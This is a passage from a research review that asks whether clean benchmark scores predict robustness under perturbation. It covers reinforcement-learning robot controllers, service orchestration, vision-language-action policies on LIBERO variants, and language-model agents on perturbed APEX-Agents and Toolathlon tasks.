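| HalfCheetah | Joint damping | 5,093 | 3,491 | 8,810 | 7,502 |
| HalfCheetah | High friction | 11,958 | 12,315 | 11,738 | 19,517 |
| Ant | Weak motors | 4,542 | 5,278 | 3,128 | 5,622 |
| Ant | Joint damping | 3,816 | 4,001 | 3,376 | 4,728 |
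| Ant | High friction | 3,796 | 3,528 | 2,207 | 4,551 |
| Humanoid | Weak motors | 8,168 | 11,620 | 5,754 | 13,981 |
| Humanoid | Joint damping | 10,108 | 12,597 | 7,790 | 15,282 |
| Humanoid | High friction | 11,099 | 14,694 | 9,265 | 19,825 |

Robust SAC beat the frozen policy in six of the nine comparisons. Its gains on Humanoid ranged from 25% to 42%, though returns varied by thousands of points between runs. On HalfCheetah, it did 14% worse with weak motors and 31% worse with more joint damping, although its training included both faults.

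Jayasinghe and colleagues attribute such failures to a known trade-off, in which a policy that must cope with many disturbances responds less precisely to each one. Too little practice with each fault could also explain them. The paper's text and tables don't give Robust SAC's return on a healthy robot, so the comparison doesn't establish whether training with faults lowered the unperturbed score.

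Adding the correction to the frozen policy changed its mean return by less than 0.5% on a healthy HalfCheetah but doubled it when the motors were weak. Two controllers can therefore have nearly the same score in the unperturbed task and very different scores under perturbation. However, the frozen policy did better without the correction under some of the most severe faults on Ant and Humanoid.

### Information about which joint is weak

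Exposure to faults may help little if the policy can't distinguish a weak robot from a healthy one. It might receive the same joint angles from both, even though the two robots need different torques. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their 2026 study of joint health.

One experiment compared three policies on eleven tasks with simulated walking robots and a robot arm. The first trained only with healthy joints. The second trained with randomly weakened joints. The third trained the same way as the second but also received an estimate of each joint's health from a network called HealthNet, which compares the commands from the last ten steps with the movements that followed. The second and third used the same training algorithm, network size and amount of training.

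On Cassie, a two-legged robot, the mean return on flat ground with weakened joints was 14.9 for the first policy, 16.9 for the second and 52.1 for the third. On Go2, a four-legged robot, the corresponding means were 12.4, 18.2 and 36.1. When the arm had to stack cubes, the first policy succeeded in 12.2% of attempts, the second in 11.1% and the third in 27.4%.

Exposure alone helped in the other ten tasks, but produced only 5% to 41% of the gain from exposure and health estimates combined. Knowing which joint is weak also helps. With one overall number in place of the separate health values, the policy reached 82% of the full method's performance.

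Jayasinghe and colleagues' results limit how far this conclusion applies. Their policy that received a fault estimate earned roughly twice the frozen policy's return on HalfCheetah with weak motors, but it did worse than the frozen policy in all six tests on Ant and Humanoid. A policy that relies on an estimate needs that estimate to be accurate and must also learn how to act on each value.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their Walker policies with healthy joints, but they excluded those cases from their robustness results and reported no separate healthy-joint scores for any robot. Their results therefore don't show whether the health-aware policy performs worse on a healthy robot. In principle it need not, because with a health estimate of 1 for every joint it can act as a policy for a healthy robot would. But an error in the estimate could make it compensate for a weakness that isn't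 there.

### Learned controllers for computing services

Computing services also use controllers, for example to decide how many copies of a program to run as demand changes. Researchers often suggest that learned versions of these controllers fail in practice because real measurements are late and noisy. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, tested this explanation on three influential systems. DeepRM assigns computing resources to jobs, Decima schedules jobs whose stages depend on one another, and a system by Rossi and colleagues adjusts the capacity of a service.

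Before running the perturbed tests, the researchers registered nine predictions. They predicted that each of the three systems would do worse than a conventional controller under each of three perturbations, namely delayed measurements, a workload with more very large jobs, and adversarial errors in the system's observations. Seven of the nine predictions were wrong.

These results are weaker evidence for learned controllers than they appear, because some of the conventional controllers were bad. In the test with measurements 10 seconds old, Rossi's system was compared with a simple threshold controller. The threshold controller reacted to overloads that had already passed and swung between the minimum and maximum number of copies, much as a feedback loop oscillates when the phase lag from a delay exceeds its phase margin. The learned controller's cost was 965 units lower.

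Khilji and colleagues then built a stronger comparison controller that works like the standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running such services. It ignores small deviations and waits before removing capacity. Against this controller, the learned one's advantage with the delay fell to 23 units. Without the delay, the Kubernetes-style controller was 32 units cheaper, so the delay reversed the ranking, but only narrowly. The reversal disappeared when the Kubernetes-style controller used a less cautious setting.

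DeepRM's advantage under delay also came largely from its opponent's inaction. The opponent's delayed decisions were often impossible to carry out by the time they took effect, and it did nothing in 69% of steps. A different rule for handling such decisions reduced DeepRM's advantage by 63%.

This can't explain Decima's results, because Decima also beat a stronger scheduler under all the perturbations at their planned strengths. But when the delay was a quarter of its planned length, the simple scheduler did better than Decima in 24 of 30 paired runs.

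The two correct predictions also provide little evidence about robustness. Both concerned Rossi's system, whose cost was already 86 units higher than the threshold controller's without any perturbation. The difference grew to 106 units with the changed workload and to 91 with adversarial errors.

Khilji and colleagues predicted greater degradation, but they tested which controller had the better score under perturbation. In DeepRM's adversarial test, only the learned controller received false observations. The attack changed its preferred action in about 70% of states, yet its lead in average job slowdown fell only from 24.5 to 23.6. The alternative actions may have been nearly as good, but Khilji and colleagues found no support for this explanation when they gave DeepRM fewer actions to choose from.

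### Earlier comparisons of training methods

An experiment from 2017 compared controllers with nearly equal unperturbed scores. Lehman and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, trained networks to make a simulated humanoid walk and selected ones with a reward of about 6,000. They used three methods:

- Evolution strategies (ES) try many random variations of the network's weights and move the weights towards the variations that score well. This maximises the average score over a cloud of similar networks.
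- A genetic algorithm keeps the best networks and mutates them.
- Trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, follows the gradient of the reward for a single network.

They then added random noise to the weights of ten networks from each method and divided the median reward with noise by the original reward. Networks from ES kept a significantly larger share of their reward than those from TRPO, which kept significantly more than those from the genetic algorithm. Because the original scores were about equal, mathematical coupling can't explain the difference. The noise was only in the weights, so the experiment didn't show whether the networks would tolerate changes in their surroundings.

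Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024), in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, tested five standard training methods, none designed specifically for robustness. They perturbed the observations and actions of policies for five MuJoCo robots, with six random seeds per method. SAC and TD3 lost the smallest percentage of reward under simple noise. But SAC lost a large share of its reward under even small changes to its actions when an attack used the policy's gradients to choose damaging ones. The ranking of training methods thus depends on the perturbation, as it does for standard and adversarial PPO.

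Liu and colleagues added up percentage changes in reward, so their ranking compares relative losses and doesn't identify the method with the highest perturbed score. In their Ant results, pushing actions in the opposite direction increased the reward for most methods, so those methods' policies weren't optimal.

One suggestion is that SAC might tolerate simple noise because its objective rewards randomness. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* later gave this idea some support. In two chaotic systems, policies trained with a larger entropy bonus tended to have smaller network weights, as measured by the product of the layers' norms. In one of the systems, the weights grew again once the bonus passed a threshold. Small weights limit how strongly a network can respond to a small change in its input, but the evidence is a correlation in only two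 systems.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked what happens after a single tiny disturbance. They measured the maximal Lyapunov exponent, which is the average rate at which two almost identical runs separate. If $d_t$ is the distance between the runs after $t$ steps, the exponent is the value that

$$\frac{\ln(d_t/d_0)}{t}$$

approaches when the starting distance $d_0$ is vanishingly small and $t$ is very large. If the exponent is negative, the runs converge. If it is positive but the movement stays within bounds, the system is chaotic. An exponent of 0.1 per step, for example, would multiply a very small difference by 10,000 in about 92 steps.

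Researchers trained policies on seven simulated tasks with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, a method that learns a model of the environment. All three methods earned high rewards, but they all produced chaotic motion in the four harder tasks, which involved standing, walking and running. The Lyapunov exponent was zero in every task when the controller did nothing, so the chaos came from the trained policies. In one walking task, changing the starting angle of the torso by 0.0005 degrees sent the robot on a very different path after about 50 steps, and the total reward varied widely.

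A controller can move chaotically and still score well when perturbed. Dreamer V3 was slightly chaotic even in simple balancing tasks, but the robot stayed in a region where rewards were high, and a small disturbance did not affect the long-run reward. Such a policy would pass a reward-based robustness test even though its exact movements are unpredictable.

Young and Pugeault cite a proof that in sufficiently chaotic systems, the expected return can vary like a fractal as the policy's weights change. Chaos can therefore cause sensitivity to small changes in both the weights and the state. This is a reason to expect the two kinds of robustness to overlap somewhat, a question the ES experiment left open, though neither experiment measured both on the same networks.

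Young and Pugeault proposed training Dreamer V3 with an added penalty on the separation of nearby runs. *GIFT* (2026) uses a similar penalty to fine-tune policies that are already trained. Its reward penalises divergence in every observed quantity, including those that the task's own reward leaves unconstrained. The fine-tuning reduced the maximal Lyapunov exponent by an order of magnitude while preserving task performance, so at least some of the chaos was unnecessary for a high unperturbed score. A lower exponent means better recovery from tiny disturbances, but it doesn't guarantee that a robot can walk with a weak knee.

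### Why these experiments don't measure the correlation

When researchers change only the training method, they can attribute any differences in the results to that method. The comparison of policies with and without health estimates is a good example, because both had the same faults, network size and training budget. But even if training affects two scores, those scores may not be correlated across a set of controllers.

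Li and colleagues' results illustrate the difference. They compared five methods in full: standard PPO, SA-PPO, BARPO and two other robust methods, RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO. The table gives the rank correlation, calculated from their results, between unperturbed return and return under the worst attack.

| Robot | All five methods | Without standard PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Walker2d | +0.3 | +0.4 |
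| HalfCheetah | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Ant | −0.3 | +0.4 |

These figures are imprecise because they are based on only four or five methods. Removing one method changes the sign for two of the robots, even though the remaining controllers are the same. Li and colleagues chose these methods because most are designed for robustness.

An engineer choosing among ordinarily trained controllers faces a different set. Li and colleagues trained 17 controllers with each method. Their individual results could show whether higher-scoring controllers trained with the same method also withstand attacks better, but the published medians do not.

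## Comparisons of many robot policies on the same tests

The largest comparisons of robot policies under the same perturbations use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it on recorded robot demonstrations. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a second family, world-action models, which start from a video model and learn to predict future images as well as actions.

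Most of the comparisons build on LIBERO, a set of 40 tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm. The tasks come in four suites of ten: picking out a bowl by its location, handling different objects, achieving different goals, and doing longer jobs such as putting two moka pots on a stove.

The best policies now succeed in more than 95% of unperturbed LIBERO episodes. The six policies in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) all scored between 96.5% and 98.1%. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) estimates that LIBERO took at most 12 months to stop distinguishing the best policies from one another. Even a network with only 90 million parameters and no component for reading instructions scored at or near the best published results in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

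### Collapse under small changes

In October 2025, two teams found that policies with high LIBERO scores could fail when the tests changed slightly. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that LIBERO tests policies on their training tasks, with starting positions that differ too little to see. They moved the target objects further. OpenVLA and π0, two openly available policies, failed completely once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. π0.5, the successor to π0, did not fail completely until about 0.4 units.

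Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies had memorised action sequences. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the spot where the bottle usually was and tried to grasp it. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm carried out the original task almost unchanged.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of perturbation. Changing the camera viewpoint cut UniVLA's success rate from 95% to 4%, and changing the arm's starting posture cut π0's from 94% to 7%. Several policies did well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target object was in a different place, which suggests that they had learned where the object usually was. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still did about as well on the object suite as with the normal instruction. When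 the instruction named a different object, the policy usually went for the original one.

Memorisation explains these failures well, but the policies were not replaying movements blindly. When researchers froze the camera images for about an eighth of an otherwise normal run in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97% to between 33% and 55%, so it needed current images to follow even its usual path. But even with current images, it succeeded in only 5% of episodes when the target moved during the approach. It may have learned to correct small deviations from a familiar path without learning to find the object. The benchmark's designers caution that such failures do not prove memorisation.

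A policy that scores lower on the unperturbed task can depend less on objects being in familiar positions. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a reasoning model with a reported score below 80% on unperturbed LIBERO. When Zhou and colleagues' test swapped the positions of objects, this model succeeded in 57.5% of episodes and π0.5 in 20.8%. Both had trained on LIBERO. However, π0.5 did better under two other kinds of perturbation, by 23 and 36 points.

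Clean scores help predict robustness, even if policies can raise them by memorising. Across Fei and colleagues' ten policies, the correlation between clean score and overall perturbed score is +0.84, calculated here from their tables. The policies with clean scores below 80% fell to 25% or less under perturbation, while those above 97% kept about 70%.

### Seventeen policies and 42 perturbations

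*LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a larger comparison, followed in October 2026 from a team that shares members with Zhou and colleagues'. It covers 12 vision-language-action models, three world-action models and two policies designed for robustness. It uses 22 static perturbations, which are fixed before an episode starts, and 20 runtime perturbations, which begin during the episode.

The researchers tested each policy on eight tasks, two from each LIBERO suite. They held these tasks out of the benchmark's own training data, but the policies' developers may have trained on them. Judging from the published percentages, they ran about 60 episodes for each combination of policy, suite and perturbation. That keeps random noise small in the overall averages, but with only eight tasks, weakness on a single task can lower a policy's score by up to an eighth.

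Static perturbations lowered every policy's success rate by 25 to 42 percentage points, and runtime perturbations lowered it by 17 to 33. The researchers conclude that high unperturbed success does not imply strong robustness, and they give an example in which the ranking of two policies reverses. FastWAM, a world-action model, succeeded more often than π0.5 without perturbations (97.8% versus 93.3%) but less often under runtime perturbations (70.1% versus 73.8%).

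Most of that reversal came from episodes in which objects moved. When the target moved as the arm approached, π0.5 succeeded in 50% of episodes and FastWAM in 21%. FastWAM did slightly better when images or commands were briefly delayed or corrupted. The better policy therefore depends on how often each kind of disturbance occurs.

The example shows that reversals happen, but not how common they are. Seventeen policies form 136 pairs. Leaving out ties, the policy with the higher clean score had the lower perturbed score in 14 of 135 pairs under runtime perturbations and in 27 of 134 under static ones. The policy with the higher clean score therefore also did better under perturbation in about 90% of the runtime comparisons and 80% of the static ones.

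### What the correlations say

The next table gives Pearson correlations calculated here from the published results for all 17 policies.

| Unperturbed score compared with | Static perturbations | Runtime perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed score | +0.89 | +0.94 |
| Drop | +0.35 | −0.22 |
| Retention | +0.50 | +0.80 |
| Perturbed score, without OpenVLA and π0 | +0.64 | +0.79 |

Weak and strong policies lost roughly the same number of points, on average 32 under static perturbations and 27 under runtime ones, which explains most of these numbers. Subtracting a similar amount from every score leaves the ranking mostly intact, so clean and perturbed scores correlate strongly. Retention, the share of its clean score that a policy keeps, rises with the clean score because 30 points is almost half of 64 but less than a third of 97.

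The two correlations with the drop have opposite signs, but neither is strong evidence of a trend. With 17 policies, a correlation needs an absolute value above about 0.48 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Mathematical coupling alone would produce a correlation of about +0.24 in the static case. Oldham's method, which avoids this coupling, gives +0.12 for static perturbations and −0.39 for runtime ones. The results therefore support the claim that better policies have higher perturbed scores, but they don't establish that better policies lose either more or fewer points.

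The researchers conclude that a high clean score doesn't guarantee a small loss under perturbation or the same place in the ranking. A single reversal is enough to show that the ranking can change. This is compatible with the strong correlations, which describe the tendency across the whole group of policies, whose clean scores range from 63.8% to 98.5%.

OpenVLA and π0 account for much of that range. Both scored about 64% without perturbation, some 16 points below the next policy, and had by far the lowest perturbed scores. Without them, the clean score explains only about 42% of the variation in static scores, compared with 78% for all 17 policies. π0's clean score is also doubtful, because Fei and colleagues measured it at 94.2%. The two teams used different tasks and may have configured the policy differently.

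Some of the 17 policies are also related. Four are variants of OpenVLA-OFT, which derives from OpenVLA, and three belong to the π0 family. Related policies are likely to share strengths and weaknesses, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 17 independent policies.

A second benchmark gives similar results. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen et al., November 2026) tested seven policies on all 40 LIBERO tasks. Clean scores ranged from 79% to 97% and perturbed scores from 40% to 63%. The correlation between them, again calculated for this report, is +0.85, or +0.74 without UniVLA, the weakest policy. The correlation between clean score and the drop under perturbation is −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with only seven policies.

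Chen and colleagues also report a reversal in ranking. Without perturbation, AVA-VLA scored 95% and CogACT 94%, but under perturbation AVA-VLA scored 49.7% and CogACT 58.3%. The unperturbed scores differ by only two episodes out of 200, so the policies may have been equally good at the unperturbed task. The perturbed scores come from 13,200 episodes each, so a few unlucky runs can't explain the gap of almost nine points. The result is better described as the unperturbed test failing to distinguish the two policies than as the better policy being more fragile.

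### Policies that score above 95%

Someone choosing a policy today will mostly compare policies with nearly perfect scores on unperturbed tasks. Five policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* scored above 95% on them. The table lists these five, with π0.5 for comparison.

| Policy | Unperturbed | Static perturbations | Runtime perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
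| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |

The top five policies are within 1.4 points of each other on the clean test, but their scores differ by up to 15 points under static perturbations and 17 under runtime ones. With about 240 clean episodes per policy, each clean score has a standard error of about one point, so the order of the five on the clean test is uncertain.

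A line fitted to all 17 policies can't reliably rank the top five either. It predicts that a 1.4-point lead without perturbations will become a 1.2-point lead under static perturbations and a 1.5-point lead under runtime ones, but actual scores typically differ from its predictions by four or five points. That error matters little when comparing OpenVLA with LingBot-VA, whose perturbed scores are at least 35 points apart.

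LingBot-VA scored highest on both the clean test and the runtime perturbations, so choosing a policy by clean score would have given the best one under those perturbations. It ranked third under static perturbations, 2.5 points behind MolmoAct2. FastWAM, which had the second-highest clean score, would have been a much worse choice.

Other tests have found similar gaps. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, ran three policies on LIBERO's spatial suite and then on Fei and colleagues' perturbed versions of it. Averaged over seven kinds of perturbation, OpenVLA-OFT's score fell from 97.8% to 67.9%, π0.5's from 98.8% to 90.3%, and VLANeXt's from 99.2% to 81.9%. In *Dynin-Robotics* (2026), the policy of that name scored 98.1% on LIBERO and 73.0% on LIBERO-Plus, while ABot-M0 scored 98.6% and 81.6%. A version of ABot-M0 tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored only 96.75%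 on LIBERO but 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus, without additional training for the perturbed tasks.

*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) notes that policies with very different sizes and designs reach these high LIBERO scores, which limits what the scores can show about robustness. Clean scores also had almost no room to rise between 2025 and 2026, so they could register little further progress. On LIBERO-Plus, the best of Fei and colleagues' ten original policies scored 69.6% in 2025, and in 2026 Higham and colleagues cited published scores of 83.9% for VLANeXt and 85.7% for π0.5.

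Two policies that succeed equally often under perturbation may not be equally safe to deploy. With a changed camera viewpoint, π0.5 and VLANeXt succeeded in 69.7% and 68.0% of the spatial episodes. Among successful runs, Higham and colleagues found that π0.5 typically moved 24% more jerkily and took 22% longer than it did without the perturbation, while the increases for VLANeXt were 3% and 4%. In one successful run, π0.5 dropped the bowl and picked it up again. Success rates don't measure jerky motion, which can wear out a robot arm.

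### The ranking depends on the fault

The overall averages combine perturbations that affect policies very differently. The clearest case is the static execution category in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, whose only perturbation is a timing fault that lasts the whole episode, such as a fixed delay or a changed control rate. Fifteen of the 17 policies succeeded in 5% of episodes or fewer, and nine of those never succeeded. The other two, X-VLA and LingBot-VA, succeeded in 71.7% and 86.7% of episodes.

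For a robot with a slow network connection, the timing-fault result could matter more than all the others combined. MolmoAct2 has the best static average but never succeeded with the timing fault. X-VLA would be far more useful on such a robot, though its static average is 10 points lower. The fault makes up less than a twentieth of the static average, so a policy can fail every trial with it and still rank first.

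Brief execution faults were much less harmful. When commands were repeated, outdated or overridden for a short time, most policies succeeded in 70% to 97% of episodes. X-VLA, however, succeeded in only about 26% of episodes when something else briefly took control of the arm. Tolerating a constant delay and recovering from a short interruption are evidently separate abilities.

Chen and colleagues found that delay had a more gradual effect. When commands arrived five steps late, their seven policies kept between 16% and 45% of their unperturbed success rates, and shorter delays did less damage. Every policy did worse with delayed commands than with randomly missing ones. This may be because a constant delay reduces phase margin throughout the run, while a feedback loop can often correct for a lost command at the next step, but neither benchmark tested this explanation.

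The next table compares five policies from *LIBERO-Pro2.0* under five individual perturbations. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged here over the four suites.

| Perturbation | LingBot-VA | FastWAM | MolmoAct2 | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 98 | 97 | 93 | 64 |
| Lasting timing fault | 87 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Shifted cameras | 6 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 59 |
| Degraded images | 81 | 10 | 96 | 92 | 61 |
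| Obstacle appears in the arm's path | 93 | 19 | 23 | 22 | 10 |
| Object dropped on the way | 1 | 38 | 67 | 66 | 0 |

LingBot-VA was the best policy overall under runtime perturbations, but it almost never picked up a dropped object. MolmoAct2 and π0.5 picked one up about two times in three. LingBot-VA was the only one of the 17 policies that usually got around a new obstacle, and much of its lead in the runtime average comes from the obstacle tests. Another policy would therefore be a better choice for a company whose robots work in clear spaces but often drop things.

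Across the 17 policies, clean success has a correlation of about −0.3 with success under shifted cameras, compared with +0.89 for the static average. The negative correlation isn't statistically significant and depends heavily on π0, which has the lowest clean score but the second-highest score with shifted cameras.

Images degraded by compression, noise and blur cut FastWAM's success rate to 10%, while every other policy stayed above 60%. This weakness accounts for part of FastWAM's low static average. Chen and colleagues found equally uneven results for individual faults. UniVLA kept only 2% of its clean success with motion blur, and OpenVLA-OFT kept less than 1% when the instruction contained extra, distracting clauses. Other policies kept more than 60% under the same conditions.

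*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tested perturbations in combination. Five policies succeeded in 70% to 88% of episodes with a tighter or repositioned container opening, and in 87% to 99% with a changed object colour or texture. With both changes at once, all five succeeded in only 9% to 13%. The researchers take this as evidence that robustness to single perturbations does not carry over to combinations. But the test had eight tasks, so success rates near one in eight would also result if the combination left only one task solvable. The researchers checked the individual perturbations in six rounds of review, and a similar check of the combinations would show how many tasks remained solvable.

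All of these results come from simulation, and the choice of faults reflects that. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does not vary mass, friction or stiffness, and it simulates a dropped object by placing it at a new location instead of letting it fall. Chen and colleagues do vary the mass and friction of objects, by up to a factor of two, and the policies kept on average about 70% of their success rate on the unperturbed tasks. Neither benchmark includes a lasting loss of motor strength like the delivery robot's weak knee, so the correlations are weak evidence about worn hardware.

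### Training data and cameras as explanations

The policies in these comparisons differ in training data, architecture and size, so it is hard to tell which of these affects robustness. The three world-action models all have clean scores of at least 97.5%, but their static scores range from 55.9% to 70.8%, so using a video model doesn't by itself determine robustness. LingBot-VA's success with obstacles could come from predicting future images, from its training data or from something else. Researchers would have to change one factor at a time to find out.

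Fei and colleagues came closer to such a test by further training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations from varied scenes. Its score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed camera viewpoints. More varied training data, which makes memorising a single scene less useful, clearly improved robustness to those perturbations.

The improvement did not carry over to the later benchmark. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the policy with the additional training scored 59.2% under static perturbations and 63.8% under runtime ones, compared with 59.3% and 64.3% for the version without it. With shifted cameras, it succeeded in only about 10% of episodes. Training on many viewpoints had evidently prepared it for little beyond the kinds of camera changes included in that training.

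The new benchmark's own training experiment gave a similar result. π0.5 was trained on 800 ordinary demonstrations and 800 that covered five types of perturbation, then tested on tasks that were not part of this training. Its average success under those five types rose from 47.9% to 70.1%, so it could apply what it had practised to new tasks. The benefit varied greatly between types of perturbation. Success rose from 20% to 96% with obstacles in the arm's path, but only from 8% to 21% with camera shifts.

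OpenVLA-OFT exists in versions with and without a camera on the robot's wrist, and the two are otherwise mostly the same. When Fei and colleagues changed the viewpoint of the outside camera, the version with a wrist camera succeeded in 56% of episodes and the other in 10%, and they concluded that a wrist camera makes policies more robust. But with the shifted cameras of *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the version with a wrist camera succeeded in 15% and the other in 65%. A likely reason is that Fei and colleagues moved only the outside camera, which left the wrist view intact, whereas the later benchmark can also shift the cameras relative to each other. A second camera can lower performance when the two views no longer match.

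## Comparisons of language-model agents and game-playing programs

Like a walking robot, a language-model agent that books flights repeatedly observes and acts. Its observations are messages and search results, and its actions are tool calls, whose results become part of the next observation. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) formally describes phone agents as acting in a Markov decision process, with screens as states and taps as actions. A tool that times out resembles a motor that doesn't respond, and a tool with a wrong description resembles a switch with the wrong label. If the user leaves out a necessary detail, the agent lacks an observation, as a robot with a dead sensor does, but the agent can ask the user for it.

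### General capability and relative loss

Xu and colleagues tested directly whether more capable models are more robust. They ran ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents tasks are professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and are scored with partial credit. Toolathlon tasks are long, involve several software applications, and are scored pass or fail.

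Each task had twelve perturbed versions, which removed, added or falsified information in the request, the procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions. A separate language model checked that each version kept the original goal and could still be solved, if necessary by asking the user. Each model tested ran 25 clean and 300 perturbed episodes per benchmark.

Xu and colleagues measured general capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a published score that does not come from these two benchmarks. They measured robustness by the relative loss, so that models with low clean scores would not look robust merely because their scores could not fall far.

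Every model did worse under perturbation, with an average relative loss of 22% on APEX-Agents and 26% on Toolathlon. Models with a higher index tended to lose less, but the association was weak. The rank correlation between the index and the share of its score that a model kept, calculated here from the published scores, is 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.36 on Toolathlon. Neither is statistically significant at the 5% level, which with ten models requires a correlation above about 0.65.

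The three models with the highest index, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3, lost an average of 8% on APEX-Agents, compared with 27% for the other seven. On Toolathlon they lost an average of 17%, compared with 35% for the others.

Models with nearly the same index score can differ widely in robustness. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scores 53 and V4-Flash 52, but on APEX-Agents V4-Pro lost 4% under perturbation and V4-Flash lost 47%. V4-Pro may have had an advantage, because Xu and colleagues also used it to choose which part of each task to perturb and how. Any such advantage didn't extend to Toolathlon, where V4-Pro lost 25% and V4-Flash 24%.

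The true association could be stronger than the measured one. The index values are the highest published for each model family, which may not match the configuration tested, and each model attempted each version of a task only once. Mismatched index values and the noise from single attempts both tend to weaken a correlation.

### General capability is not the clean score

The index measures something different from the clean score on a given benchmark. Kimi-K3 has the third-highest index but the lowest clean score on APEX-Agents, 40.0. It also had the smallest relative loss there, 2.5%, so the model that lost least was either one of the most capable or the least capable, depending on the measure. Despite this small loss, its perturbed score of 39.0 was only the eighth best of ten.

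The next table compares the two predictors. All the figures are rank correlations calculated here from the published scores.

| Quantities compared | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| General index and share of score kept | +0.30 | +0.36 |
| Clean score and share of score kept | −0.13 | +0.77 |
| General index and perturbed score | +0.40 | +0.53 |
| Clean score and perturbed score | +0.65 | +0.98 |

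On both benchmarks, the clean score predicts the perturbed score better than the general index does. On Toolathlon, perturbation barely changed the models' ranking. Weak and strong models lost similar amounts, 4 to 9 points, so models with higher clean scores retained a larger share of them, as was true of the robot policies.

On APEX-Agents, V4-Flash had the highest clean score, 88.0, but fell to seventh place under perturbation with 47.0. Leaving it out raises the correlation between clean and perturbed scores from +0.65 to +0.88, so clean scores predicted the perturbed ranking of the other nine models fairly well. However, two of those models, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max, had the same clean score of 64.0 but scored 54.1 and 36.4 respectively under perturbation.

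Using the same 25 tasks for the clean and perturbed tests makes the comparison within each benchmark fairer, but other tasks might give a different ranking. The Toolathlon tasks are the 25, out of 79, for which all runs finished within the computing budget, so they are not a random sample.

Across the ten models, robustness on one benchmark barely predicted robustness on the other, with a rank correlation of +0.05 between the relative losses on the two. GLM-5.1, for example, had the third-largest loss on APEX-Agents and the third-smallest on Toolathlon. This may be partly because the benchmarks are sensitive to different perturbations. Among the five models with detailed results on both, changes to the written procedures caused the largest losses on APEX-Agents, while missing information in the user's request caused the largest losses on Toolathlon.

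### Errors that the agent doesn't notice

A large, obvious fault can reduce an agent's success rate less than a small, plausible one. In tests of Hunyuan-3-High, removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered success by about 5 percentage points, while rewriting a tool's description lowered it by 21 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that a missing tool causes an error the agent can see, whereas a tool with a false description still runs without a visible error. The comparison used only about 20 cases of each kind, and the tasks differed between them.

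One APEX-Agents task shows how such an error spreads. The agent had to calculate how much value a company would gain by buying another. The buyer's shares trade at 17.1 times earnings (here, earnings before interest, tax and some other costs), the purchase price is 4.5 times earnings, and the target earns $466 million. The correct answer is $(17.1 - 4.5) \times 466$, or about $5,872 million. The perturbation deleted the 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation, but the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could read. The agent neither looked it up nor asked for it. It multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is the purchase price.

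Xu and colleagues read 30 episodes that V4-Flash had failed under perturbation after succeeding in the clean version. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. It did not suspect an error in its instructions, notes or tools in any of the 30. An agent has little reason to check its inputs in clean tests, so it can score well on them without ever checking. However, V4-Flash had the largest relative loss on APEX-Agents, and other models may check more often.

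Success rates also do not reflect how much longer successful runs can become under perturbation. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded under perturbation, it used 73% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on average. The median barely changed, so a small number of very long runs caused the increase.

### Fifteen models with unreliable tools

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. Their measure of robustness to faults is

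$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\!\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\ 1\right),$$

where $\text{Acc}_0$ is the accuracy in the clean test and $\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}$ the accuracy with faults. This is retention, capped at 1. The cap makes noise one-sided. An agent that happens to do better with faults gets no credit for it, but one that happens to do worse loses points. Two more ratios of the same kind cover changes in data formats and rephrased instructions, and the robustness score is the average of the three.

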